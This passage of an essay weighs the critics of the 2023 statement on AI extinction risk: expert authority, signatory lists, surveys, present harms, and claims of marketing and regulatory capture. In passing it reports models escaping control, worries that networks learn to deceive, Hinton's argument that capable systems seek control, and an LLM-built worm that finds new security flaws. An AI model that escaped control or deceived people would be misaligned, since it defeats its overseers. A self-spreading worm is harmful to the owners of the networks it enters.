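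Cowen is right that it could, but this helps Hinton more than it hurts him, because someone can reject everything Hinton says about consciousness and still share his worry. Cowen also leaves out the argument Hinton had made in May about why capable systems will tend to seek control. He admitted that he wasn't addressing the best case for worrying about AI. His post examines Hinton as an authority, and it is fair on that point, since being superb at building neural networks doesn't make someone convincing on the philosophy of mind.

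Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University researcher who once worked under Bengio, made a different complaint to VentureBeat that month, one that applied to organisers and journalists rather than to Hinton. He had "immense respect" for Hinton and Bengio, but disliked the story of the "hero scientist", because thousands of people had built machine learning together. He thought this story explained why such letters always had the same two names at the top.

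Cho also gave a reason for discounting expertise here. Judging a future danger requires deciding how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, and Cho said that both choices are subjective in a way that the hard sciences are not. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks helps with some of this, such as whether a network could learn to deceive people, but much less with how governments or companies would respond. Cho applied the same reasoning to himself and said he rarely told people his own view of AI risk.

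The organisers' best answer is the modest one Hassabis later gave, that the names showed the subject was worth discussing. The signatories' authority is good evidence of that.

### What a list of names can prove

A signature normally shows that the signatory agrees with the text. Hinton's can safely be read that way because he had said much the same in interviews, but not every signatory's can. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, and on 1 June 2023, two days after the release, he wrote, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had noticed the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and agreed that AI belonged with them, but had not paid enough attention to the word "extinction". He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. One case doesn't show that misreadings were common, but Schneier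 was a careful reader and the text was very short.

A long list of signatories shows that many people agree, but not how many declined to sign. If CAIS had asked 400 people, 350 signatures would mean near-unanimity, whereas the same number out of 10,000 would suggest that most experts were indifferent or opposed. Even a count of refusals would be hard to interpret, because some people, including Cho, don't sign petitions at all. The lack of a rival list also proves little, since Cho, for one, thought it would be ridiculous to write a letter declaring that there was absolutely no chance of a rogue AI.

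No one can infer a probability of extinction or a policy from the list of signatories either. It includes Schneier, who saw no extinction risk, and Krueger, who came to want a global shutdown.

A survey suits the question better because it also records the answers of people who aren't worried. The New Atlantis cites one from 2022, in which experts estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median estimate was 10 per cent.

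The research group AI Impacts ran a larger survey in autumn 2023 of people who had published in leading AI venues. About 15 per cent of those contacted took part, a total of 2,778. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median was 5 per cent when the question was about AI in general and 10 per cent when it was about losing control of AI. These medians contradict each other if taken literally, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The respondents were probably guessing, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

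Even so, the survey tests a claim critics made against the statement. Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk?*, cites the computer scientist Chris Manning's view that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community doesn't share the fears of those who talk loudly about existential risk. Manning was right that most researchers were less alarmed than the loudest voices, but the typical respondent did not dismiss the risk, putting it at about one in twenty.

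### No plausible route to extinction

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, responded in a letter about a week after the statement came out. He said he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He did see risks such as bias, inaccurate output, job losses and concentration of power. Ng also repeated the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that new technologies always cause a moral panic, with examples such as the fear that elevators would cause brain fever. These examples prove little, because anyone can pick out false alarms in hindsight and leave out technologies that people were right to fear, such as nuclear weapons.

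His main complaint was stronger, since the statement does not explain how extinction would happen. Unusually for a critic, he also announced that he would talk to people who believed in the risk and report back.

One of them was Hinton. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, Hinton wanted the consensus that he and Ng called for that June because, as long as researchers disagree, other people can pick whichever expert suits their agenda. The two also thought that researchers urgently needed to settle whether chatbots understand what they are saying. This was agreement about what to discuss, and Ng did not concede that AI could kill everyone. (The article also says, wrongly, that Hinton supported the pause letter.)

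LeCun was blunter. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he called an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". Roose noted on the day of the release that LeCun had not signed, but it isn't clear that anyone had asked him to, so this may not have been a refusal.

LeCun and Hinton disagree about whether today's AI systems understand the world. LeCun holds that a system has to act on the physical world to understand it, which chatbots can't do. Hinton joked to the New Statesman that this was "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who can't act on black holes. His answer is incomplete, because astrophysicists spent their childhoods acting on ordinary objects first. The dispute may also matter less than both men think, because a system that can break into a computer network is a problem for the network's owner whether or not the system understands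 what it is doing.

Other critics in 2023 pointed to the weakness of existing systems. In *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, an Atlantic article of 2 June, Wong (2023) wrote that GPT-4 and similar programs had improved "only incrementally". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, told him that developers were adding data and parameters without fundamentally changing how the systems worked.

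That premise no longer holds. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that coding agents are now part of everyday software work, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their models escaping control. At the August 2026 conference that Buntz covered, Hinton also described a computer worm that University of Toronto researchers had made with language models. An ordinary worm looks for the same security flaw everywhere, but this one finds new flaws as it spreads. A year earlier, Wong's own magazine had already run *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) under a line that called the industry's apocalyptic voices "harder to dismiss".

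The failure of that premise doesn't show how AI could cause human extinction, though. An AI that escaped a test environment would still be many steps from killing everyone. Hinton's argument about control explains how people might lose power to an AI, but not why the AI would then kill them or let them die.

Ng now accepts that AI brings cybersecurity risks, but objects to the story that it is "becoming a separate species that could take over the world". At the same conference he said that people build up a huge amount of context over their lives that AI lacks, and that he saw no plausible way for AI to close this gap for many decades. As an example, he said that AI produces one or two decent ideas in a brainstorm, along with several ridiculous ones. This is thin evidence for such a long forecast, particularly after the last three years. Hinton told the same audience that AI would be smarter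 than people at everything within "the next few to 20 years", and "probably less", according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs*.

LeCun has not changed his mind either. Capacity reports that he does not expect human-level AI any time soon. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", because some high school students have become depressed after reading about them. If so, that is a reason to speak carefully to teenagers, but it doesn't affect whether the fears are correct.

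### Present harms, and Hinton's silence at Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI group, and in 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their tendency to repeat the prejudices in their training text. Google told her to remove its employees' names from the paper. She left after a dispute. Google says she resigned, but she says it fired her. Margaret Mitchell, another leader of the ethics team, lost her job soon afterwards.

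Hinton was a senior figure at Google throughout and did not publicly defend either of them. When CNN's Jake Tapper asked him about this on 2 May 2023, he said that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

Mitchell answered the next day, in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. She was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power, and said he was skipping over discrimination and hate speech to worry about "something farther off". Whittaker, who had organised protests inside Google and says it pushed her out in 2019, called his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She also said the harms Hinton ranked lower were existential for the people who suffered them.

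Both women spoke about four weeks before the statement appeared. Hinton gave his fullest reply after it, in August, in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). In that article, Gebru said he had been nowhere to be seen when she lost her job. Hinton said he had never dealt with her at Google, and had kept quiet because colleagues he trusted disagreed about the case. He still thought replacement by a more intelligent AI was the more serious threat, but added that bias and discrimination were happening now and that people needed to confront them urgently.

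Hinton's explanation is believable, and his silence in 2020 doesn't make extinction any more or less likely. Whittaker's criticism of his character was weaker than her argument that warnings only work if the people who give them are safe. She argued that a senior scientist who says nothing when a company punishes a critic helps to keep the next critic quiet. CAIS described nearly the same problem when it explained why it wanted a public list of names, and public support from well-known people would have helped Gebru in 2020.

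Hinton and Whittaker also used "existential" in different senses. For Hinton it means a threat to the whole species, so discrimination doesn't qualify, however bad it is. People who rank dangers by the worst that could happen will put extinction first, while those who rank them by how certain and near they are will start with existing harms. Schneier, for one, agreed with three other commentators that the more urgent risks deserved more weight.

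Criticism of the statement itself began on the day it came out. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Gebru, told Popular Science that talk of hypothetical risks distracted the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". Hendrycks answered such critics by saying that societies can manage several risks at once.

Hendrycks is right as a matter of logic, and nothing in the 22 words ranks present harms below extinction. In practice, though, attention is limited. Cho said that extinction talk was "sucking the air out of the room", and he had read the whole transcript of a Senate hearing on AI without finding one proposal for dealing with its immediate harms or benefits. But that hearing took place two weeks before the statement, so the statement can't have caused the lack of proposals. Von der Leyen, on the other hand, quoted the statement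 to hurry along the EU's AI Act, much of which deals with uses such as hiring and facial recognition, where Gebru and her colleagues had found harm. These examples don't show how much attention the statement diverted overall.

### Marketing and regulatory capture

Some critics suspected that the warning was good for business. *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (Los Angeles Times, 30 May 2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called CAIS's funding opaque and speculated about a link between the campaign and AI executives' requests for regulation. The article also quoted the columnist Brian Merchant, who had written in March, before the statement was published, that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position.

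Within weeks, an editor's note in VentureBeat's interview with Cho addressed the funding. According to the note, CAIS reported getting over 90 per cent of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Most of the money therefore came from philanthropists rather than the companies whose leaders signed, although Moskovitz signed too. This did not satisfy Cho, because both donors are prominent in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He blamed the movement for driving the whole debate about extinction.

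Wong set out the case against the companies in more detail. The linguist Emily Bender told him that talk of extinction advertises the product by making it seem "so powerful it might eliminate humanity". Whittaker added that companies which ask for a new regulator can shape it to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. Wong's best evidence is that Altman asked the US Senate for regulation in May 2023, and days later said that OpenAI might leave Europe if the EU's rules were too strict.

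This shows that Altman wanted some rules and not others, as most executives do, but not that he was pretending to be afraid. Wong notes that Altman had written about the danger before OpenAI existed. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes a reporter's observation that the statement, unlike the pause letter, asked for nothing that would slow OpenAI down. That is true, so signing required little of an executive and was weak evidence of sincerity. But Hendrycks had left out proposals to get people with different views to sign.

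Wong's article doesn't mention Hinton, who is an awkward case for the theory. In October 2023 Ng told the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were lying about some of the risks to bring in strict regulation and shut down competition. Hinton replied on X, in a post that SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted on 31 October. He described Ng as claiming that the extinction risk was a "big-tech conspiracy", and as evidence against this he wrote, "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat."

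The post overstates his reason for leaving, since he later said he was going to retire anyway. Its defence of Hinton himself still holds, because he had no employer's product to promote when he signed. He did have some money in the industry, including in the AI company Cohere. But Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had publicly called talk of AI launching an extinction-level event unproductive, so Hinton was not repeating the company's message.

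His reply doesn't cover the executives who signed. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not left their companies, and Hinton's honesty doesn't show what their motives were. LeCun, who was then at Meta, raised this problem with Hinton. Business Insider quotes him as saying that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their businesses by banning open research and open models. This criticism assumes that Hinton was sincere, so his sincerity doesn't answer it.

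LeCun was also fairer to the executives than Ng had been. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, he said that some of them were "genuinely worried", though wrong, and that they thought it was fine for them, but not for everyone else, to build powerful AI. He had his own interest in the debate, since Meta was giving its models away and stood to lose from limits on open models. By May 2026 he was harsher. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying "Don't listen to CEOs", because they have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful, although he was talking mainly about predictions of mass job losses.

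Ng made the capture argument again at the August 2026 conference. According to Buntz, he said companies that had warned of extinction were now lobbying against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hinton was also suspicious of the industry, but he thought AI companies, like tobacco companies, would rather have no regulation at all and had spent a lot of money persuading the public that regulation would only slow them down.
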